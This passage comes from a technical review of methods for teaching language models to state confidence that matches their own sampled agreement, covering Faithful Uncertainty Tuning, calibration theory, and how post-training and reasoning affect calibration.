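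A plain average of these scores over many questions favors models that answer consistently. A model that never hedges scores 0.9 if its average agreement is 90%. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the responses into ten bins by confidence, average the scores within each bin, and give every bin equal weight. The result is called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, for an average of 0.5 across all ten. The five GPT and Gemini models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. Asking for hedges raised the best result to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to the models' agreement.

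Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has no relation to its agreement. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, but other uninformative models score higher. If a model hedged every answer at 50%, the average gap across the bins would be 0.25 and its score would be 0.75. If it picked its decisiveness at random between 0 and 1, it would score about 0.67. A score of 0.75 can therefore come from real self-knowledge or from giving every answer the same hedge, and we can tell which only by examining the hedges.

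### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning step by step

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) to train models to report raw agreement. The method first samples ten one-sentence answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a dataset about mostly obscure people and works, using the model's unaltered probabilities.

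For every answer, a DeBERTa classifier then counts how many of the other nine samples don't contradict it. A fixed table turns this share into a hedge. The table follows a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues (2022) of the probabilities that people attach to such phrases. With nine comparisons, the possible results are:

| Other samples that don't contradict the answer | Agreement | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
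| 9 | 1.00 | certain |
| 8 | 0.89 | very likely |
| 7 | 0.78 | quite likely |
| 5 or 6 | 0.56 or 0.67 | likely |
| 4 | 0.44 | possible |
| 3 | 0.33 | somewhat doubtful |
| 2 | 0.22 | unlikely |
| 1 | 0.11 | almost impossible |
| 0 | 0.00 | impossible |

The next step adds the hedge to the answer. In the "interweave" version, another language model, Mistral 12B, rewrites the sentence as "It is likely that Henry I was born in Yorkshire." In the "postfix" version, which takes less compute, a template adds "It is likely." after the original sentence. The last step is ordinary fine-tuning on the hedged answers for three passes through the data. Producing the training data took 15 hours and each fine-tuning run about two and a half hours on a single H100 GPU.

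In the ten invented samples about Henry I (seven Yorkshire, two Normandy, one Wiltshire), each Yorkshire answer matches six of the other nine and gets the label "likely". The Normandy answers get "almost impossible" and the Wiltshire answer gets "impossible".

These last two hedges are poorly worded. Low agreement means that the model seldom gives the answer, whereas "It is impossible that Henry I was born in Wiltshire" denies the answer outright. Eikema and colleagues had to tell the judge model in their evaluation not to read "impossible" as a denial, an instruction that ordinary readers don't get. A numerical label of 0% or 11% would be less misleading.

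### Why every sample gets a label

FUT is meant to change how the model words its answers without changing which answers it gives. The training data therefore includes all ten samples. If it included only the most common answer, the model would learn to give that answer every time.

Eikema and colleagues prove that a model that fits the hedged data perfectly will make each claim with the same probability as the original model. Let $Y$ be a random answer from the original model, $f(Y)$ its hedged version, and $n(\cdot)$ a function that strips away wording and hedges, leaving only the claim. Hedging doesn't change the claim, so $n(f(Y)) = n(Y)$ for every answer, and each claim is therefore as probable in the hedged data as in the original model's answers.

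Real training can depart from this ideal. The rewriting model may alter a claim by mistake, and a few thousand questions don't determine the model's behaviour on all others. Eikema and colleagues also balanced the training data across ten confidence levels. If they did this by dropping or repeating individual answers, they would have changed the proportions for some questions. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that the labels stay fixed while training changes the model they describe. So the proof doesn't settle whether the answers stay the same, which has to be measured on the trained model.

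### Faithfulness and accuracy after training

Eikema and colleagues trained three models and tested each on 932 new PopQA questions. They also tested the largest on two other sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. GPT-5 scored each answer's decisiveness and compared the answer with 20 samples. In checks on 100 examples each, its decisiveness scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with human scores, and 92% of its contradiction verdicts were right. The table shows the binned faithfulness scores.

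| Model and test set | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | FUT, interweave | FUT, postfix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B, PopQA | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 13B, Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| OLMo 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Most of the trained scores are close to 0.75, which a model would earn by hedging every answer at 50%. The 13B interweave model did not do this on PopQA. It used "possible", the 50% hedge, for only 7% of its answers, and "impossible" or "almost impossible" for 54%. Assigning the same mix of hedges to the answers at random would give a score of about 0.64. The model scored 0.78, so it had learnt something about which of its answers it would repeat.

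The hedges also appeared when the 13B model sampled its answers. It scored 0.76 with plain sampling, 0.80 with sampling that excluded the least probable tokens, and 0.78 with greedy decoding. Replacing the hedges with a different set of phrases, from "highly improbable" to "definite", gave a score of 0.80.

The two trained versions were slightly less accurate than the original 13B model under the plain prompt, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points across the three test sets. The largest loss was on Natural Questions, where accuracy fell from 44.7% to 41.1%. The original model did better when the prompt asked for hedges, and the loss relative to that prompt was as large as 6.9 points. The grading was lenient in that it accepted any response containing the reference answer, so it would have accepted "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*" as correct.

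To check whether training had changed the answers themselves, Eikema and colleagues drew 20 samples per question from the 13B model before and after, and had a language model group them by meaning. They compared the two sets by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's shares. If Yorkshire rose from 70% to 80% and Normandy fell from 20% to 10%, the distance would be 0.1. The distances after training were close to those between two sets of samples from the untrained model. The postfix version changed the answers less than switching to the prompt for hedges did.

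This supports the claim that FUT leaves the answers mostly unchanged, though the grouping was imprecise. Compared with hand grouping on ten questions, it had an adjusted Rand index of 0.48, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no better than chance. When the samples are widely spread, small shifts can also change the answer a user sees. For the question of who directed *Two of Us*, the original model's greedy answer was Bruce Beresford, and the trained model's was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director".

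### Where the trained hedges fail

The interweave version of the 13B model worded 94 of its 932 PopQA answers less faithfully than the original model did. The largest losses were on questions where its samples agreed, because an unhedged answer is already nearly perfect there and adding doubt can only make it worse. Fifty answers, some of them among the 94, scored below 0.5. "Very likely" was about twice as common in these 50 as in the whole test set (16% against 7.5%), so the model also overstated its agreement in some cases.

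The postfix version had 196 answers below 0.5. The model followed 72% of them with "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible", which suggests that it often expressed its strongest doubts about answers it would repeat. Eikema and colleagues think a hedge within the sentence may be easier to learn because it reads more naturally.

They also trained a version that outputs a number instead of words, using a small network added to the language model. It scored 0.81 on PopQA, and only eight answers scored below 0.5. But it never predicted a confidence above 0.8, and 120 answers were less faithful than the original model's. Scattering its predictions at random would give about 0.70, because most of them lie in the lower middle of the scale, where large gaps are rare. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that numbers work better than words.

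### Later tests and a reinforcement learning alternative

FUT did less well when another group tried it on other models and tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on PopQA with the original code and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and multiple-choice science. Because nearly empty bins can distort the original score, they used a revised one that covers only the range of agreement each model shows. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those above.

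| Method | Llama: faithfulness | Llama: accuracy | Qwen3: faithfulness | Qwen3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The prompt, from *MetaFaith* (2025), asks a model to reflect on its own confidence before it answers. On Llama, it worked as well as FUT and required no training. Qwen3 lost 17 points of accuracy after FUT, far more than any model lost in the original experiments. One possible reason is that FUT's training examples are all one-sentence answers, which are too short for working through a mathematics problem. Liu and colleagues also found that FUT worked poorly at low levels of agreement and led models to repeat the same hedges throughout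 longer texts.

Their own method has the model write a numerical confidence after each sentence and rewards it for numbers close to the agreement among its samples. The model must also predict how faithful its numbers are, and good responses count for more when that prediction is accurate. A second model can then turn the numbers into hedges that suit the text.

The comparison with FUT favours Liu and colleagues' method in two ways. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned their models on raw agreement labels for responses from all ten test datasets, while FUT was trained only on PopQA. Their reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers, which may explain why accuracy rose on Llama. The full method therefore needs an answer key, which FUT doesn't need.

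With *MetaFaith*-style prompting, three commercial models reached 69% to 78% accuracy, much higher than these small trained models, but scored lower on faithfulness: 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three have since had successors.

Such models may still use hedges consistently, but not in the way people do. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They defined what a phrase meant for a model as the average agreement of the sentences in which the model used it. Within one dataset, these averages predicted the agreement of new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. On other datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

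Much of the apparent stability in the order of the phrases came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged ones, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. A reader therefore can't learn what "probably" means in a given model's answers and rely on that meaning everywhere, which is a reason to train models on a fixed scale, in words or in numbers.

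### Models that reason first

Reasoning models write long chains of text before they answer, and these chains often express doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, checked whether this doubt matches the agreement among the model's own samples. For up to 20 steps in a chain, they kept the text before the step, sampled ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the model's original step. The revised faithfulness score was 0.66 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.67 for QwQ 32B. Prompts that had helped ordinary models made almost no difference.

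Training a model to reason can even lower its faithfulness. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning chains. On graduate-level science questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while the confidence in the model's token probabilities rose slightly. Faithfulness by that measure dropped from 0.80 to 0.60, as the fine-tuned model had learned a hesitant style that had little to do with its uncertainty.

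The result depends on how one measures a model's confidence. The DeepSeek model scored 0.78 instead of 0.66 on the same chains when confidence was measured by token probabilities. Across models, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with token-based confidence but only 0.10 with agreement among the sampled continuations. These continuations also measure agreement on the next step, whereas FUT's labels measure agreement on the final answer.

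Two papers are more favourable to reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were consistently better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), the stated confidence of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was a poor guide to correctness when the model answered at once, but became nearly as reliable as semantic entropy when it had to reason for longer. Both papers compare confidence with correctness, whereas Gani and colleagues compare the wording of each step with the model's own uncertainty, so a model could hedge at random while reasoning and still state a sensible confidence at the end.

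### Faithful reports of wrong answers

The main objection to raw labels is that a model can faithfully report a mistaken belief and still mislead the reader. In the invented example about planets, where nine of ten samples wrongly give Venus, FUT would teach the model to write "It is very likely that Venus is the closest planet to Earth on average." That sentence would earn a nearly perfect faithfulness score.

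Eikema and colleagues accept that a model trained with FUT can still be confidently wrong, but they treat correctness and communication as separate problems. In their view, the model's original training or tools that look facts up should make its beliefs accurate, while FUT only makes its existing uncertainty visible. Training for correctness would need known answers and could replace the model's own beliefs with error rates from a particular dataset. Yona, Geva and Matias similarly call the remaining confident errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can remove.

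This is a reasonable way to divide the research, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the finished sentence. The table of hedges comes from studies of how probable people think an event is when they read "likely". Yona and colleagues likewise define decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to the claim. FUT instead uses these phrases to express the chance that the model would repeat its answer. Even if a model scores perfectly, readers will therefore mistake its agreement rate for the chance that the answer is true.

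A more literal wording, such as "I give this answer about nine times in ten", would be accurate even for Venus, but many readers would probably still take it as a 90% chance of being right. The further the model's agreement is from its accuracy, the more misled they would be. Trainers can measure this gap, and partly correct it, if they know the answers to some of the questions.

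## When agreement matches the chance of being right

A reader who takes a model's agreement rate for its chance of being right isn't misled if the two numbers are equal. They don't have to be equal on every question. A raw label is a correct probability if, among all answers with an agreement rate of $s$, a share $s$ are right:

$$\mathbb{P}(Z = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Here $S$ is the agreement rate of an answer, and $Z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The condition requires that of 1,000 answers with an agreement rate of 0.9, 900 are right. "Venus" can be one of the 100 wrong answers, so one confident error doesn't break the condition. A model breaks it by making more or fewer such errors than its agreement rates imply. Whether a model meets the condition also depends on the questions, so it could succeed on ordinary trivia but fail on trick questions.

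### Two gaps

Zollo and colleagues split the calibration error of any confidence score into two parts. Take all the answers that receive the same confidence $C$. Their average agreement rate is $\mathbb{E}[S \mid C]$, and the share that are right is $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C]$. Adding and subtracting the average agreement rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr) + \mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C].$$

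The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

In words, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the gap between confidence and agreement plus the gap between agreement and accuracy.

Suppose a trained model states 80% confidence in a group of answers whose average agreement rate is 75%, and 60% of them are right. The model is 20 points too confident. Of these, 5 points come from stating more confidence than the agreement rate, and 15 come from the agreement rate being higher than the accuracy. More samples per question or better fine-tuning could remove the 5 points, but the other 15 would remain because they depend on the questions and on the model that supplied the samples.

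Closing the gap between stated confidence and agreement can make calibration worse if the gap between agreement and accuracy has the opposite sign. For example, a model that states 80% confidence when its agreement rate is 90% and its accuracy is 75% is 5 points too confident. Training it to report its agreement rate exactly would make it 15 points too confident.

Experiments by Zollo and colleagues show how large the second gap can be. They sampled 100 answers per question, which leaves little sampling error, so most of the calibration error is the gap between agreement and accuracy. The table gives averages for the five Qwen3 models they tested, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The calibration error in the table is a version of ECE that gives extra weight to large gaps.

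| Dataset | Accuracy | Calibration error of agreement | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 91% | 0.037 | 0.795 |
| PolyMath (multilingual mathematics) | 85% | 0.064 | 0.903 |
| SciQ (science) | 61% | 0.168 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 49% | 0.123 | 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 38% | 0.204 | 0.718 |

On TriviaQA, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but the level of agreement was far from the actual chance of being right. The low errors on mathematics are less impressive than they look, because when a model is right nine times in ten and its answers nearly always agree, there is little room for a gap between agreement and accuracy. Part of the error on the other datasets may come from grading, which counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, whereas agreement required two-way entailment. Larger models weren't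 better calibrated, with an error of 0.081 for the smallest and 0.120 for the largest.

### How next-token training could close the second gap

Developers don't train base models to make their agreement rates match their accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how the match could arise anyway. The theory covers only the model's most common answer to a question, when the model samples at a temperature of 1.

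The argument starts from the training loss, which is the same in pretraining as in ordinary fine-tuning. Added up over an answer, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. A loss of this kind punishes both too much and too little confidence. Imagine a set of questions on which the model's leading answer has a 70% share but is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on the leading answer's share is

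$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696.$$

If the model lowered the leading answer's share to 60% on these questions, this part would fall to about 0.673. The model could do this without learning which answers are wrong, by multiplying the probability of every wording of the leading answer by 0.64 and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's modal answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this type, in which the multiplier depends only on the leading answer's share, would lower the model's loss. Calibration therefore depends on whether training makes the adjustments that would lower it.

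Their next step is to assume that pretraining has already made any improvement that the model could easily learn. They have proofs only of weaker versions of this assumption. They point out that language model developers stop training before the loss on held-out text rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point to misclassify fewer images, which may be why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

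The last step is about which adjustments are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't lower the probability of "Paris" as a meaning directly. The answer might begin "Paris", "It's" or "The capital", and the model has to change the probabilities of these first tokens before it has settled on a city. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the required change. If $r$ is the multiplier for the leading answer and $g$ is the probability that the text will end in that answer once the model has written a given token, then that token's probability must be multiplied by

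$$1 + (r - 1)\,g,$$

followed by the usual rescaling. With $r = 0.64$, a token that always leads to "Paris" gets a factor of 0.64, a token that leads there 70% of the time gets 0.75, and one that never does gets 1.

To make the adjustment, the model must therefore be able to predict its own answer, starting before the first token. It needs the share of its leading meaning to choose $r$, and it needs $g$ at each token. Neither quantity depends on which answer is correct. If these predictions are available inside the model, the adjustment takes little extra computation. They probably are available for "What is the capital of France?", but for a long calculation the model may be unable to predict its answer until it has done the calculation.

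### What the theory leaves out

The theory compares a model's answers with the answers in text like its training data. If that text often repeats a misconception, the model can match it well and still be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore wouldn't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong. The question about the closest planet is similar because "Venus" is a common wrong answer.

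The theory also barely covers minority answers. Suppose that, on each of a set of questions, a model gives three answers with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. If the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions and none of the three is right on the rest, the 70% labels are correct, but the 20% and 10% labels are too high because those answers are never right. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration of the full distribution is too much to expect, because it would require too many adjustments for a model to learn. If trainers make an example from every sample, calibration of the most common answer covers only some of the labels.

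Calibration at a temperature of 1 also doesn't carry over to other temperatures. In the earlier single-token example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the leading answer's rate from 0.70 to 0.84, so a calibrated base model would become 14 points overconfident.

### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues predicted from the theory that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, and that training to maximize reward or reasoning before the answer can each break calibration. They tested these three predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

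Two of the four datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, were mathematical, and the latter consists mainly of competition-level problems. The others were TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset. Every prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or number, a full sentence, or reasoning followed by an answer. They used reasoning only for mathematics. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

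Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as large ones, and calibration error showed no relation to accuracy. A weak model can be well calibrated if its answers vary more on the questions it tends to get wrong.

This table gives the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2. The post-trained versions are those that developers trained further to follow instructions and reason.

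| Model | Base, word or number | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The table omits the post-trained models' one-word answers, where errors exceeded 0.9. Qwen models often reasoned even when the prompt asked for a single number. Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those responses, so the ones they kept may be unusual.

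### After post-training

Many post-trained models in these tests were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Rewarding correct answers can cause this. Suppose a model's first choice is right on 70% of a set of questions and its second choice is right on the other 30%. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions, it is calibrated, and 58% of its samples are right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it always gives its first choice, 70% are right. The reward therefore pushes the agreement among its samples towards 100%, although its first choice is still right only 70% of the time.

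Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to see which kind of training harms calibration. The base model and a version fine-tuned only on example responses had fairly low calibration error. The error was much higher in a third version, which was trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. This result fits the theory, because DPO uses a different kind of loss.

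Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model poorly calibrated. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident on MMLU regardless of which data they were tuned on. It also fine-tuned several models on a single set of example responses and found that softening the training targets reduced calibration error, so tuning without softened targets had left some error. The theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and instruction data may have little in common with exam questions.

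Post-training sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on sorting users' requests into categories. Calibration got worse in five pairs and better in three, including Qwen2.5 3B, whose ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085. In both this study and the one on MMLU, models chose from fixed lists, so the results are only indirect evidence about agreement on open-ended questions.

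Post-training may make agreement less unreliable as a measure of confidence than it makes token probabilities. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) studied Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of an early Google model. Tuning made the model much more accurate, but its answer probabilities became a worse guide to whether the answers were right. Confidence scores based on repeated samples corrected much of this problem, especially on ambiguous questions.

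Tuning can make the samples less varied. Proskurina and colleagues found that their models' explanations for an answer became more alike after instruction tuning, even after accounting for differences in length and in the chosen answer. Removing the chat format from a tuned model would probably undo little of the harm to calibration, because in the multiple-choice tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuning added 13.1 points to ECE on average and the chat format added only another 2.7.

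### After reasoning

Reasoning broke calibration even in base models, making them underconfident, as the Qwen3 table shows. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, when a base model reasons through a GSM8K problem many times, the most common answer is almost always right but makes up only a modest share of the samples. If an answer with a 60% share is right 95% of the time, using the raw share as the confidence label teaches the model to state 60% instead of 95%.

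According to the theory, this happens because the model can't predict, before it starts reasoning, what answer it will reach. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter had to state immediately, without reasoning, the answer the original model would give, even when the original model would reason first. The adapters learned from 50 samples per GSM8K question and were tested on 2,000 held-out questions. The test measured how far each adapter's distribution of answers was from the original model's.

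Each model answered in three styles, giving 15 cases. The model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter predicted its answers well. Predictions were poor and calibration error was high in the cases with reasoning, and also when the smallest model answered in sentences. Because the reasoning cases account for most of this pattern, the test is weaker evidence about differences among models that answer directly.

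The test requires no answer key, so trainers could use it on new questions to check whether a base model's agreement is likely to be calibrated. A post-trained model could pass the test without being calibrated, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is also very easy to predict.

The post-trained models tested with reasoning were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Post-training pushes agreement up and varied reasoning can hold it down, so the two effects may partly cancel. This might explain why, with reasoning, the post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration errors (0.099 to 0.154) than the base models (0.202 to 0.230). Reasoning can also concentrate samples on a wrong answer.

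### Sampling across wordings

Agreement measured with one prompt can miss uncertainty that appears when the question is reworded. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is better to spread a fixed number of samples over several paraphrases. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family now several generations old. Each model gave 12 answers per question, either all to one wording or two to each of six wordings.

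Their measure of uncertainty was the spread of the answers' embeddings. They call their results calibration, but the score is AUROC, which measures discrimination.

| Model and dataset | 12 samples, one wording | 12 samples, six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2 chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

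Paraphrasing barely helped the base model but recovered about half of the chat model's disadvantage. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. With two wordings and six samples of each, differences between wordings made up 38.0% of the chat model's total spread on TriviaQA and 34.0% of the base model's. A model that ignored wording would have a figure of about 17%, so the base model was sensitive to wording too. With six wordings, the two models were nearly equal on this measure.

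Paraphrasing the question also helped GPT-3.5, another old model. On TriviaQA, 12 samples of one wording gave an AUROC of 0.835, and three samples of each of four wordings gave 0.874. One sample of each of six wordings gave 0.849, which was still better than 12 samples of one wording. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which depends on clusters of equivalent answers as agreement labels do, rose from 0.801 to 0.831 with four wordings. Raising the temperature also improved discrimination but reduced accuracy somewhat, whereas paraphrasing didn't reduce it.

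Post-training doesn't always make a model more sensitive to its input. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) compared ten instruction-tuned models with the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and found that nearly all the tuned models were more consistent when the input changed slightly. Those models learned from example responses, while Llama 2 chat was also trained by reinforcement learning from human ratings, which may account for the difference.

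The results suggest computing agreement labels from ten samples, two for each of five wordings of a question. Suppose a model answers "Yorkshire" 90% of the time to one wording of the Henry I question and 50% of the time to another. The average, 70%, depends less on how the question happens to be phrased than either figure does.

Averaging in this way can't raise the modal answer's true share, because no answer's share of the combined samples can exceed the average of the top answers' shares under each wording. Paraphrasing should therefore improve calibration in an overconfident model but worsen it in an underconfident one, such as a base model that reasons. Cox and colleagues didn't measure this.

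The averaged label no longer estimates how often the model would repeat its answer to the user's exact prompt, so it is better suited to trainers who want a guide to correctness than to those who want a faithful report of agreement.

### The models that supply the labels

The condition for raw labels is best supported for base models that answer short questions directly at a temperature of 1. Trainers usually sample from the post-trained model they want to train, often at a lower temperature or after reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, and Xi and colleagues compared labels using reasoning models. In such cases the theory gives no reason to expect that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right, although it doesn't rule this out.

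Taking the confidence from the matching base model instead can fail badly. Zollo and colleagues used the base versions of the five Qwen3 models to assign probabilities to the post-trained models' responses. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this gave a calibration error of 0.291, compared with 0.120 for the post-trained model's own agreement, and an AUROC of 0.434, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that the long reasoning of a post-trained model is too unlike the text that the base model learned from. They didn't try sampling fresh answers from the base model. Agreement among those answers might be calibrated, but it would apply to the base model's answers, and the post-trained model may answer differently.

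## Repeated wrong answers and scattered right answers

Agreement can differ from accuracy because a model repeats a wrong answer or because its samples scatter around a right one. Suppose trainers sample 20 answers per question, and give an answer a 95% label if 19 of them agree with it and a 30% label if six do. Training on these labels can then have four results:

| | 19 of 20 samples agree | 6 of 20 samples agree |
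|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | "95% confident" after a true answer | "30% confident" after a true answer |
| The answer is wrong | "95% confident" after a false answer | "30% confident" after a false answer |

The Brier score averages the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness, which is 0.90 for "95% confident" after a false answer and 0.49 for "30% confident" after a true one. Some of both are expected even when the labels are calibrated. But if 150 of every 1,000 answers labeled 95% are wrong, instead of the expected 50, the model learns to be ten points overconfident on such answers. If 600 of every 1,000 answers labeled 30% are right, instead of 300, it learns to be 30 points underconfident on those.

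Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted how often GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right or wrong with high or low agreement on 800 financial questions. They compared a model's answer to each question with its answers to three altered versions, such as translations or versions with reordered options, and treated an agreement score of 0.8 or more as high. Of 23,170 comparisons, 84.5% were right with high agreement, 6.8% right with low agreement, 3.5% wrong with low agreement and 5.2% wrong with high agreement. Agreement was high in 60% of the errors, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

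Agreement was still informative, since answers with high agreement were right 94% of the time and the others 66%. But discarding every low-agreement answer would only have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The comparisons also count the same question many times, under different alterations, so these totals greatly overstate the number of distinct errors.

### Errors that a model repeats in every sample

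In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. They take the greedy answer to a question, draw 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5, and test all the answers for two-way entailment. If all 16 mean the same and the greedy answer is wrong, the error is self-consistent. If even one sample differs, they call the error "inconsistent", although an answer that 14 of 15 samples repeat would still get a confidence label of 93%.

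The count depends heavily on temperature. Suppose an answer is a single token with a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1, and its only rival has a probability of 0.1. The model would give the more likely answer 15 times in a row 21% of the time at that temperature, but 83% of the time at 0.5.

Tan and colleagues counted both types of error in nine instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to get the highest possible confidence label than a smaller model's.

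Unanimous answers don't necessarily become less reliable as models grow, because larger models also give more unanimous right answers. If 100 of 1,000 questions produce self-consistent errors at any model size, but unanimous right answers rise from 400 to 700, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong falls from 20% to 12.5%.

To see whether any signal reveals these errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each pairing of four models with two datasets. Both sets contained right answers, but the wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one set and all self-consistent errors in the other. The table gives the lowest and highest of the eight AUROCs for each source of confidence.

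| Source of confidence | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Model's own true/false judgement | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on internal activations, trained with known answers | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If the samples behind every wrong answer are unanimous, a right answer can at best tie with the wrong ones on agreement. If 80% of the right answers are also unanimous, agreement has an AUROC of 0.40.

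The declines in the other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples. These declines suggest that repeated errors also resemble right answers in the model's token probabilities and internal activations, and that trainers can't expect another confidence measure taken from the same model to detect them all.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat its errors. Most comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary ones can't settle this, because the models also differ in training. Qwen3 models avoid this problem because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the parameters.

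Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 in both modes on 1,171 problems, drawing eight samples per problem from each model in each mode at a temperature of 0.6. These runs produced half of the study's 74,944 samples, and four other models produced the rest.

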